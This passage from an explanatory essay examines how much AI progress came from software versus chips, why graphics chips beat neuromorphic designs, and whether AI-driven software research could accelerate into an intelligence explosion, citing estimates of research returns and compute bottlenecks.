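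Forethought used the study's first version to estimate software progress if training runs had stayed at 1e18 FLOP. The software gain up to 2025 would have been 155-fold rather than 21,400-fold, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months rather than every 7. Most of that 155-fold gain would still have come from the transformer.

The measured rate of efficiency gains also depends on which model is used for comparison. A series of ever larger modern transformers appears to become 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, even if nobody invents anything. The same series shows no growth in efficiency when compared with a simpler transformer, under the study's assumptions. A fast historical rate therefore doesn't prove that researchers were discovering new methods at that rate, because they may have been spending more and more money on the transformer, which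 was invented in 2017.

Hardware also influenced which inventions succeeded. The original transformer paper from 2017 presented its design as easier to run in parallel than earlier ones, and graphics chips are fast only when they can do many calculations at once. An LSTM has to finish one word before it can start the next. (Whether good ideas lost out because they didn't suit the available chips is a separate question, sometimes called the hardware lottery.)

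A software idea can depend heavily on hardware, as Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, learned early on. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, he describes his 1990 undergraduate thesis, in which he spread the training of a neural network over 32 processors. He thought 32 would be enough to train impressive networks, but it took about a million times as much computing before they worked on real problems, around 2008 to 2010. Although the basic training method was already known in 1990, for almost twenty years it would have looked like a small contribution to progress.

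### The view from Google

Google designs its own chips and models. Stellar Moments, an online summary of a talk by Dean, says he estimated that scale contributed a factor of 20 and better algorithms a factor of 50. By that estimate, software provided 57 percent of the doublings, more than chips and spending combined. But these are round numbers reported second-hand, and direct statements by Dean and his colleagues are less one-sided.

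In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* (2026), Dean attributes Google's progress to "a whole bunch of things up and down the stack". Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that "the algorithms are following the hardware", because arithmetic now takes much less time and energy than moving data. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes a billion multiplications but involves only about three million numbers, including the result, so a chip can do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches. Shazeer thinks deep learning took off largely because it consists of such multiplications.

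The contributions of hardware and software are hard to separate when a speed-up depends on both, as it does with low-precision arithmetic. A chip can fit many more multipliers if each one handles 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, but this only helps if the model still works with the less precise numbers. According to Shazeer, neither side would make the change alone. Algorithm designers dislike low precision because it is risky and irritating, and chip designers build what algorithm designers ask for, so Google had to decide on both together.

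The Next Platform (2023) reports a talk in which Dean's Google colleague Amin Vahdat credited specialised chips, faster memory, liquid cooling and better networks with a hundredfold gain in performance per dollar. He said AI would not have come so far on general-purpose computers. The Next Platform estimated that models were growing tenfold a year while chips improved two- to threefold at best, so companies had to make up the difference with more chips and better models. This estimate supports the view that better chips alone could not have produced the progress, but it doesn't show that software contributed more than spending.

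### Better data or better models?

Software progress can come from improving the model or the text it learns from. Patel and Han compared the two in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a published model design and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained different combinations of design and dataset with up to 1e19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

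Better text raised efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. Changing both at once raised it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, not the 44-fold that multiplying the separate gains would give. So at this scale, software improved at about the same rate as chips have since 2023.

That is far below Ho's guess of tenfold a year, partly because of scale again. Many changes to model design help only in large training runs. Others keep a large run from failing without saving any operations, and Patel and Han think preventing failures has been their main value. Careful filtering of data, by contrast, may matter less in leading models, because a small model has room for only the best text, while a large one can learn something from almost anything.

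Ho doubts that scale explains everything. In early 2026, he pointed out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than an old invention that helps only as training runs grow. He also notes that if software efficiency improved tenfold a year, the software behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Data could account for much of it, but Ho isn't convinced that the total would reach a million.

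### Gains after the first stage of training

Nearly all these measurements concern the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that improvements increasingly come from what developers do after this stage, including letting a model use more computing before it answers. Reinforcement learning, the part of later training in which a model learns by trial and error, has been especially important for mathematics and programming.

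The first models trained to reason at length appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of model ability has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning improved results on some tests as much as the transformer did. Ho and his colleague Arden Berg estimate that on difficult science and mathematics questions, reasoning helps about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute.

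This gain requires extra energy for each answer, and it probably depends on scale. A model can learn by trial and error only if it sometimes succeeds, and small models often don't. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably works better in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the gain from the transformer changes with computing power, but nobody has done the same for the gain from reinforcement learning.

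*The Price of Progress* (2025), another study led by Gundlach, found that the price of running a model to reach a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The study then limited the comparison to open models, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This gave an estimated software gain of about threefold a year. The estimate is more relevant to the second premise than any figure for training, although it measures dollars rather than joules.

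Counting operations can also miss improvements in hardware. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips had grown 2.6-fold. The same amount of raw computing could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much work by agents. Better software could explain some of that gain, but so could faster memory, which helps a chip run large models without raising its maximum number of operations per second.

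## Why did graphics chips beat brain-like chips, and did the type of chip shape the AI that was built?

Graphics chips beat neuromorphic (brain-like) chips mainly because memory costs much less beside a processor than inside it. A neuromorphic chip stores every connection strength inside the processor, which saves energy but limits the size of the network it can hold. Cannell gave this explanation in the 2015 exchange, years before anyone ran a modern language model on either design.

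### The chips of 2015

Cannell compared an ordinary graphics card with two neuromorphic chips: HICANN, from a research group in Heidelberg, and IBM's TrueNorth. He scaled HICANN up to the area of a graphics chip.

| | HICANN | TrueNorth | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections it can hold | 1 million | 256 million | 1 billion or more |
| Connections used per second | about 1e12 | similar | about 1e12 |
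| Manufacturing process | 180 nanometres | 28 nanometres | 28 nanometres |

HICANN could use each of its million connections a million times a second, and the graphics card could use each of a billion connections a thousand times a second. Both come to a trillion uses a second, but the best networks of the time already had 1 to 10 billion connections. Holding even the smallest of these on HICANN would have taken a thousand times as much silicon.

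A graphics chip works through a large network piece by piece, fetching connection strengths from memory as it needs them. Cannell estimated that a transistor for computing cost about ten times as much as one for memory, so it made sense to buy a lot of memory and have it share a small amount of computing circuitry. A neuromorphic chip saves the energy that fetching uses, but it needs expensive silicon for every connection, including those it isn't using.

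A chip with a physical synapse for each connection also can't store a connection strength once and reuse it across the network. Suppose an image-recognition network applies an edge detector with nine connection strengths at 40,000 places in a picture. A graphics chip can store the nine numbers once and reuse them, while the chip with physical synapses has to store 360,000. It also can't easily keep the strengths in compressed form and unpack them when it needs them. Cannell thought these disadvantages made each other worse, because the chip with the least room for connections also couldn't save space on them.

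Wei Dai pointed out that HICANN's much older manufacturing process put it at a disadvantage. Cannell agreed, and estimated that the graphics chip had about 40 times the transistor density. At that density HICANN would have about 40 million connections, still far fewer than the graphics card. TrueNorth is a fairer comparison because its process was as modern as the graphics chip's. It held a quarter as many connections as Cannell's minimum figure for the card, and stored each one with only a few bits.

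### Did neuromorphic chips catch up?

Both men expected neuromorphic chips to win on cost once their manufacturing caught up, though Cannell said this would depend on how Moore's law ended. He also thought graphics chips had plenty of room to improve, and he was writing software that he said ran some networks at least ten times faster.

Eleven years later, graphics chips are further ahead in memory than they were then. IBM's newer chip, NorthPole, which DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues describe in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (2025), has 192 megabytes of memory spread among its computing cores. At 4 bits each, that is room for at most 384 million connections, one and a half times as many as TrueNorth. An Nvidia B200 has 192 gigabytes beside the processor, enough for 384 billion. (NorthPole's designers did gain a lot of speed, whereas IBM had deliberately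 made TrueNorth slow to save energy.)

The memory inside processors uses six transistors for each bit, and Olin-Ammentorp notes that its area has not shrunk much with recent manufacturing processes. The memory beside a graphics chip is slower but much denser. Engineers still have no memory that is both as dense as the kind beside the chip and as close to the computing circuits as the kind inside it. The brain does have such memory, and Olin-Ammentorp estimates that its synapses store 200 to 2,000 times as much information as the largest of the 170 AI chips in his survey.

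Software has also kept graphics chips ahead, Nvidia's in particular. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of AMD's MI300X. The chip is rated at 1,307 trillion operations a second, about a third more than Nvidia's H100. In an independent test it reached only about 620 trillion and was slower than the H100, because AMD's software was less mature. The problem is worse for neuromorphic chips, which need entirely new programs. *SpikeToken* (2026) describes a method of preparing text for neuromorphic language models, but its developers couldn't measure the method's energy use because they had no access to the chips.

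The idea of keeping connection strengths next to the computing circuits has done better than the chips that imitate neurons. Groq and Cerebras, two American companies, make conventional digital chips that rely on memory inside the processor. The drawback Cannell described remains, as a model with 70 billion connections needs about 576 of Groq's chips but fits on a single MI300X. Customers accept this because the chips produce answers quickly. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology for a reported 20 billion dollars, and a month later OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras.

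The 2015 forecast had no date, so it hasn't failed. But Wei Dai's reason for it now looks incomplete, because better manufacturing has improved the memory beside the processor far more than the memory inside it.

### The hardware lottery

If graphics chips won because of cost, the AI that people built on them may have won for the same reason. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

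Her main example is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust each connection, in 1963, and others reinvented it twice by 1988. By 1989 researchers were using it to train networks to recognise images. It took about three decades for most of the field to accept deep networks as promising, and Hooker mainly blames the hardware. Ordinary processors are good at long sequences of varied instructions, but a neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once.

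Some companies built special machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s. Many were designed for logical reasoning, and none had enough customers to pay for new versions. Graphics chips had millions of customers who wanted to play video games. When researchers tried them on neural networks in the 2000s, the savings were enormous. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same job with two cores and four graphics chips.

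This is strong evidence that hardware can delay a good idea, although the late arrival of large collections of labelled pictures, such as ImageNet, also contributed to the delay. There is less evidence that hardware holds good ideas back permanently. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles, which runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten other networks on chips that suited them, and Hooker acknowledges that this kind of question is hard to answer.

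She is more convincing about why a winner stays ahead. A new chip cost 30 to 80 million dollars and took two to three years to develop, and it paid for itself only if people used it for more than three years. Chip designers therefore prefer to support ideas that already sell. Programmers do the same, and have put more work into making transformers fast than into making capsule networks fast. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges the transformer's comparison of words so that the chip doesn't have to write a large intermediate table to memory. The first version reached 25 to 40 percent of a chip's top speed and the second 50 to 73 percent.

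### Do brains and networks differ only in their hardware?

Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience and on large-scale machine learning, disagrees with Hooker about how much luck was involved. He argues that brains and artificial networks use the same basic method, which is to train a large, flexible network to predict what comes next. In his view they look different mostly because each is adapted to its hardware:

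| | Brain | Network on graphics chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits | Energy, space in the skull | Speed of memory; fast only at multiplying large, full grids of numbers |
| Connections | Few, and mostly quiet | Many, including a lot that aren't needed |
| Hard problems | Runs the same circuit repeatedly | Passes the problem through many layers |
| Learning | One experience at a time, in order | Large batches of shuffled examples |

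Millidge says he states this more strongly than he believes it, and he accepts that some of the differences are in the algorithms. But his claim fits the fact that engineers can often delete a large share of a trained network's connections with little loss, which suggests that the full grids were used because they suit the chip. He also thinks a brain probably has to do more computation for each experience because it can't average over a large batch. That would fit experiments in which models learned more from a fixed amount of text when they trained on it many times.

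If Millidge is right, a language model redesigned for a brain-like chip should look more like a brain and work about as well. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, provide a small test. Loihi 2 is Intel's neuromorphic research chip, and it is badly suited to ordinary transformers. They therefore used a model with 370 million connections that differs from a transformer in two ways:

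1. Each connection strength is −1, 0 or +1, times a common scale. The chip can then add and subtract instead of multiplying, and it can skip the 35 percent of connections that are zero.
2. The model carries forward a running summary of the text, as an LSTM does.

Both changes make the model more like Millidge's picture of a brain. On six multiple-choice tests it scored an average of 39.6 percent, against 41.1 for a transformer of the same size. Guessing would score about 33, so the transformer's lead over guessing was about a quarter larger than the other model's. Training mattered much more than design. Qwen2-500M, a transformer with only 35 percent more connections, scored 51.1, and Abreu and colleagues expected better training to raise the other two to a similar level.

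The result supports Millidge at small scale. It may not hold at large scale, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with computing power, and the same could be true of its advantage over newer designs that keep a running summary. The model also came out of research done on graphics chips, so the test can't show what people would have invented if they had only had chips like Loihi 2.

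Hooker and Millidge could both be right about the past. Chips clearly influenced when neural networks succeeded and which kind succeeded. The two disagree about whether a different chip would have led to AI with different abilities, or to AI with a different design but much the same abilities.

### Same abilities on different companies' chips

The leading AI companies don't all use the same chips, so comparing their models is a natural experiment in whether the type of chip shapes the AI. OpenAI has trained its models mainly on Nvidia's graphics chips. Google trained Gemini models on its own TPU chips, including the v5p. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on a cluster of about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. It also uses chips from Google and Nvidia. Huawei has trained its Pangu models on its own Ascend chips.

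GPT, Gemini and Claude are all among the strongest models in the world. They write, program and solve mathematical problems in much the same way, and no known difference between them comes from their chips. The transformer also moved easily between chips, since Google's researchers first trained it on Nvidia's and it became the standard design on all the others. Huawei's models are less useful for this comparison because US export controls limit which advanced chips Chinese companies can get and how many.

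But these chips are so similar that a large difference would have been surprising. The table compares how many operations each can perform in the time it takes to read one byte from the memory that holds the model.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Operations per byte read |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 gigabytes | about 300 |
| Google TPU v5p | 95 gigabytes | about 170 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 96 gigabytes | about 230 |
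| IBM NorthPole | 0.2 gigabytes | about 16 |
| Groq LPU | 0.2 gigabytes | about 2 |

(The NorthPole figure is for 8-bit numbers and the others are for 16-bit numbers.)

A program that performs only two operations on each byte it fetches will leave an H100, a TPU or a Trainium2 idle almost all the time. All three are therefore better suited to software that uses each connection strength many times before fetching the next, as the transformer does in training. Groq's chip would be busy with two operations per byte, and a brain uses each synapse where it is, so neither needs this kind of software.

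The natural experiment therefore shows that the choice between similar digital chips has had little visible effect on what AI can do. But it has no proper controls, since the companies differ in their data, budgets and staff, and copy one another's methods. It also can't show what would have happened if the cheapest chips had been of a very different type, because nobody has trained a leading model on a neuromorphic chip.

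### Language models on brain-like chips

People can at least run trained language models on neuromorphic chips and measure the energy they use. Abreu and colleagues estimated that a language model on the neuromorphic chip Loihi 2 would use 0.405 joules per token when serving one user. Transformers of similar size used at least 0.719 joules per token on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, and ran about a third as fast.

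This twofold saving is less impressive than it looks. The Loihi figures are early estimates, based partly on running one block of the model on one chip. The transformers stored each connection strength as a 16-bit number, while the Loihi version used 8 bits. Since fetching these numbers takes much of the energy, an 8-bit transformer might have closed most of the gap.

Abreu and colleagues also found that Loihi 2 used at least 14 times less energy than an H100, but that difference reflects software more than chips. A model with 370 million 16-bit connections takes up 0.74 gigabytes. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, so its memory could support about 4,500 tokens a second. The transformer in the test produced at most 23 a second. When the task was reading a long text instead of writing one, the H100 used less energy than Loihi 2.

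Later work reports larger savings. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) cites a model of the same type that used up to ten times less energy on several Loihi 2 chips than on small graphics chips. It also cites a model that communicates in spikes, like neurons, and has about 1.5 billion connections. That model was almost 20 times as energy-efficient on a reconfigurable chip as on a graphics chip.

IBM's NorthPole can run much larger models because engineers can divide a model among many cards. DeBole and colleagues needed 16 cards for a model with 3 billion connections, 84 for one with 8 billion and 440 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. NorthPole, which does ordinary arithmetic, is therefore an exception to *SpikeToken*'s conclusion that language models exceed the capacity of even the largest neuromorphic systems. That conclusion may still be true of chips with spiking neurons.

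The next table compares these chips with the B200 that ran Qwen 3 32B. The B200 figures for 1 and 28 users come from the batching formula, and the NorthPole figures count only the cards.

| Chip | Connections in the model | Users at once | Joules per token | Joules per token per billion connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 0.37 billion | 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| NorthPole | 3 billion | 28 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
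| NorthPole | 8 billion | 28 | up to 0.46 | up to 0.06 |
| B200 | 32 billion | 1 | 10 | 0.3 |
| B200 | 32 billion | 28 | 0.48 | 0.015 |
| B200 | 32 billion | 512 | 0.15 | 0.005 |

With 28 users, NorthPole needs about half as much energy per connection as the B200 when it runs the smaller model, even though its 12-nanometre process is several generations older. It loses this advantage on the larger model, probably because 28 users are too few to keep 84 cards busy. The B200 uses the least energy per connection of all when it serves hundreds of people. Loihi 2 uses the most, although some of that may be the fixed energy overhead of running such a small model.

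Neither neuromorphic chip comes close to a thousandfold saving, and a busy data centre would gain little from using them. They make more sense in a robot or a phone that serves one user.

Memory manufacturers are trying a compromise that brings computing and memory closer together, as in a brain, but still runs transformers. They put small processors inside the memory chips. Samsung has built memory in which these processors can read data four times as fast as a chip outside could. A research design called AttAcc uses such processors only for the transformer's comparison of words and runs the rest on a graphics chip. This made a model with 175 billion connections up to 2.67 times as energy-efficient.

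### Letting physics do the arithmetic

More radical designs replace digital arithmetic with a physical process that gives the same answer. In analog in-memory computing, each connection strength is stored as the conductance of a tiny component. Applying a voltage produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up, so the circuit multiplies and adds without fetching the connection strengths from memory. The result is slightly noisy, and converting between analog and digital signals takes energy. Photonic chips do similar calculations with light. Thermodynamic chips use random fluctuations caused by heat, which ordinary chips have to suppress, to draw the random samples that some AI methods need.

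A company can also wire one finished model permanently into a chip. This eliminates the energy used to fetch connection strengths, but the chip becomes useless when a better model replaces the one it contains. This design is an extreme version of the trade-off between energy efficiency and flexibility that Cannell described in 2015.

The best-funded of the radical projects is Unconventional AI, an American company that raised 475 million dollars in December 2025. Its founder, Naveen Rao, had earlier started Nervana, which Cannell mentioned in the 2015 thread as a company building dedicated chips for neural networks. Rao now wants to compute with oscillators, small circuits that produce regular pulses. The company's first model, Unconventional's *Un-0*, uses a standard description of how oscillators influence one another, the Kuramoto model:

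**rate of change of θᵢ = ωᵢ + sum over j of Kᵢⱼ × sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)**

Here θᵢ is the position of oscillator i in its cycle, ωᵢ is its natural speed, and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. The K values act as connection strengths. The oscillators start at random positions and pull on one another until they reach a pattern, which a decoder turns into a picture. In a physical chip, the oscillators would pull on one another directly, so the chip wouldn't have to calculate their motion step by step.

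Un-0 doesn't yet show that this saves energy, because it runs on ordinary chips that simulate the oscillators. The thousandfold energy saving that Rao hopes for was still a projection when the model came out in June 2026. Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*, reports that the largest of Un-0's six versions has 16,384 oscillators. According to The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model*, the company's paper found Un-0's results comparable to those of established image generators. But its images are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and it doesn't handle language.

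By October the company had its first test chip and had nearly finished a second, as Nellis (2026) reports in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*. The company hasn't published energy measurements from either chip. Rao had expected to need three years for research and five to develop a product, and he credits AI tools with the faster progress.

In *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, Peddie (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has a longer schedule and wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new type of chip, possibly a neuromorphic one. His benchmark is the brain's power use of 20 watts. On that schedule, Intel's chip would arrive between 2036 and 2041. If AI matches human ability in all areas before then, it will probably do so on digital chips much like today's, unless a company like Rao's produces a new type of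 chip first.

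## Could better software alone carry AI far past human level?

After AI matches human ability, better software could probably make it several orders of magnitude more efficient without any new chips. The speed of these gains is much less certain. It depends mainly on whether each improvement speeds up the search for the next one enough to keep progress from slowing, and published estimates disagree on whether it would.

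Cannell expected progress to slow once machines match the brain. In *Brain Efficiency* he reasoned that if the brain is near the practical physical limits of efficiency, machines will have used up most of the possible gains by the time they match it. A year later, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he wrote that efficient brains would leave "little to no room for recursive self improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI.

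In his 2022 essay, Cannell estimates the room left for hardware improvement from how long Moore's law can continue, and he notes that the essay doesn't directly address software efficiency. In 2023 he extended the argument to software. He thinks intelligence rests on one fairly simple method, roughly Bayesian inference (revising beliefs in proportion to the evidence), which evolution found several times. Beyond that method, he thinks a learner's intelligence depends on how much computing goes into its training. On this view, a much smarter AI needs far more computing, because there is no much better method to find.

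### Human ability without human efficiency

In a reply to the 2022 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, wrote that energy made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing. He argued that it would not matter if a machine used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as the mathematician John von Neumann, as long as it was smarter and thought a thousand times faster.

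The arithmetic supports him. A brain uses 20 watt-hours for an hour of thought. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a machine that used ten thousand times as much electricity would cost $20 an hour to power, which is less than many professionals earn. One that used a billion times as much would cost $2 million an hour. Cannell and Kokotajlo agreed that a billionfold gap in energy use would rule a machine out and that a thousandfold gap wouldn't. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized agent would rent for $5,000 to $20,000 a year, including about $2,000 for power and cooling.

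Cannell and Kokotajlo also meant different things by human level. Cannell's argument depends on machines reaching human ability and human efficiency at about the same time. Kokotajlo defined human-level AI by what it can do, regardless of cost. The first such machine may therefore be very inefficient, and the less efficient it is, the more room there is for later improvement. Cannell expected the first brain-sized agents to use a hundred times as much energy as a brain, which would leave room for a hundredfold gain in energy efficiency.

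A machine doesn't have to be the size of a brain either. A reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* thought a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory", and pointed out that humanity uses very little of its energy to run brains. Eight billion brains at 20 watts each draw 160 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of the world's energy use.

Another reader concluded that electricity supplies would limit AI to about a billion brains' worth of computing until it could build more power plants. Kokotajlo doubted that this total is a good measure of ability. He wrote that SpaceX's staff use about as many calories as the same number of ninth graders.

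Kokotajlo was willing to accept most of Cannell's claims about efficiency but still expected only weeks to pass between human-level AI and superintelligence, because he expected the gains to come from software. He rejected the claim that software could get no more ability out of each operation. Cannell answered that a competitive training run takes months, which is true, and that nearly all recent progress had come from more and better hardware. But even if software improved only twofold a year, it would still have provided about 30 percent of the growth in effective compute since 2023.

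### How many orders of magnitude are left?

In a rough research note from March 2025, Forethought estimated how far effective compute could grow before it reaches physical limits.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 12 | The most efficient possible learner |
| Chip technology | about 2, or 6 | Today's type of chip, or the Landauer limit |
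| Chip production | about 5, or 14 | Solar power on Earth, or the sun's whole output |

The software figure is the sum of two gaps. GPT-6 is assumed to take 1e29 FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime of learning, and Davidson and Houlden think a learner could be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. Together these give 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

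The lower figure for chip technology is the 200-fold gain that Ho and colleagues consider possible. The higher figure is based on the Landauer limit, at which a joule can erase 3e20 bits. If each 8-bit operation erases ten bits, that allows 3e19 operations per joule. Current chips perform about 1e13, so they could improve by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

The estimate for chip production is really about energy supply:

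1. Data centres used 1 to 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and 10 to 20 percent of data centres worked on AI. AI chips therefore used 0.1 to 0.3 percent.
2. That share could rise a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30 percent.
3. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Multiplying by a hundred gives 300,000, a little over five orders of magnitude.
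4. Collecting all the energy the sun emits would add about nine more.

These are upper limits, and some are very remote. Using 3,000 times as much energy as today would mean capturing about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Forethought accepts that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches these limits.

Cannell could accept much of this. His practical minimum of 1.6e-15 joules for an 8-bit operation leaves room for current chips to become about 60 times more energy-efficient, which is not far from Forethought's lower figure. He would reject Forethought's higher figure for conventional chips, because it requires arithmetic that loses almost no energy in its intermediate steps. His argument sets no limit on how many chips people can build.

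The main disagreement is about software, and it depends on how much better than a brain a learner could be. The next table shows how the estimate changes with that assumption. Its last column replaces the hypothetical GPT-6 with a model trained on 1e26 FLOP, which is much closer to current training runs.

| How far the best learner beats the brain | Room left, starting from 1e29 FLOP | Room left, starting from 1e26 FLOP |
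|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 orders of magnitude | 2 orders of magnitude |
| By 4 orders of magnitude | 9 | 6 |
| By 10 orders of magnitude | 15 | 12 |

The top row applies Cannell's first premise to learning. Even in that row, software could improve a hundredfold before machines learn with as few operations as a person does. With the smaller starting point, the middle of Forethought's range falls from 12 to 9. All these figures assume the starting model is about as capable as a person. They are no more certain than the estimates for a lifetime of learning and for the best possible learner.

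Software efficiency can probably still improve a great deal, but at past rates of threefold to tenfold a year, a gain of twelve orders of magnitude would take between 12 and 25 years. That gain could come much sooner only if AI speeds up software research.

### When better software finds better software

Economists describe this with an equation for how research produces progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a version that can be written like this:

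**growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β**

A is software efficiency, R is research effort, and c is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. For example, AI researchers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing repeated text from training data.

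Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A:

**growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)**

Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually combine the two as r = λ ÷ β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency enables enough research to make the next doubling come sooner, and the result is a software intelligence explosion.

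The table shows what r does to the schedule if the first doubling takes six months and λ is 1.

| r | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 | 5 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 4.5 years |
| 2 | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

The value of r changes the schedule by years over the first ten doublings and by centuries over forty. Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold gain, which would advance AI considerably even without an explosion. The fastest schedule, with r at 2, is unrealistic because its tenth doubling would take about eight days. Cannell's objection about training runs applies here, since testing a new method at full size takes months.

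### Is r above 1?

Nobody can observe λ and β separately. But if software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured in doublings a year. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running a model improved about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings, which gives an r of 1.07.

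Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill:

| What improved | Estimated by | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
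| Several kinds of software | Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 |
| Running language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates of r are above 1, but four of the six ranges include 1. The true uncertainty is larger than these ranges suggest, because estimates of software progress run from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. With the same growth in staff, those two rates would give r values of 0.55 and 4.8.

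Counting only staff also tends to overstate r. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and laboratories use many of them for experiments. Some of the progress therefore came from more computing for experiments, and that part would stop if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

### Can research speed up without more chips?

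If a laboratory suddenly had a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse this problem with a standard formula from economics. With equal weights on computing and labour, it is:

**research output = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))**

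K is computing for experiments, L is labour by people and AI, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

**research output = 2 × K × L ÷ (K + L)**

If K and L both equal 1, output is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises output to 1.82, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. No amount of labour can raise it above 2.

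That ceiling depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited labour can multiply output |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Without new chips, an explosion requires r above 1 if σ is above 1, and r above 2 if σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal. If σ is below 1, an explosion can happen only if each discovery makes the next so much easier that human researchers alone could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. But these are conditions for endless growth, and a laboratory could make enormous progress without meeting them. With σ at 0.9, for example, research effort could still rise several hundredfold before the shortage of chips stopped it.

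Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a laboratory that can easily replace labour with computing will buy much more computing per employee. When they measured computing in operations, they got a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and computing can easily replace each other.

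They then counted experiments close in size to the largest models and got −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The answers differ because operations became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment near the size of the largest model became more expensive as models grew.

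We can't tell from the data which is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every laboratory used a third as much computing for research as for training, in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't matter, but a changing one could invalidate both results.

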